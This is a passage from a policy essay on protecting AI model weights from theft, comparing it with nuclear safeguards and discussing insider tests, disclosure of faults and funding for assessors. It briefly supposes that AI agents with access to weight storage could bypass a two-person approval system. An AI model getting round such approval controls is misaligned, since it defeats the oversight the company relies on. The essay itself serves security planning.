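Copying weights is also harder to detect than stealing uranium. A nuclear operator can measure its material and find some missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. The files are very large, so limits on outgoing data can help, but a company might learn of a theft only when its model turned up elsewhere, and no inspection could then get the copy back.

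The definition of an insider could soon be too narrow. A company might give AI agents access to the systems where it stores its weights, and a rule requiring two people to approve a copy would not cover an agent that could bypass the approval system. The lead states would need to revise the test every year, and their partners would need to accept the revisions without renegotiating the whole text.

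Publishing the table also carries some risk, because a thief who reads about an unrepaired fault learns that a weakness exists, though not where it is. Governments could withhold that column until the company had fixed the fault, but then a company that never fixed it would look the same as one that had passed.

This would also need money. Assessors would have to understand both AI systems and staff vetting, and developers would be competing to hire the same people. Unless Britain and Singapore paid for a team like the one behind the nuclear pledge on insiders, the first tests might never take place.
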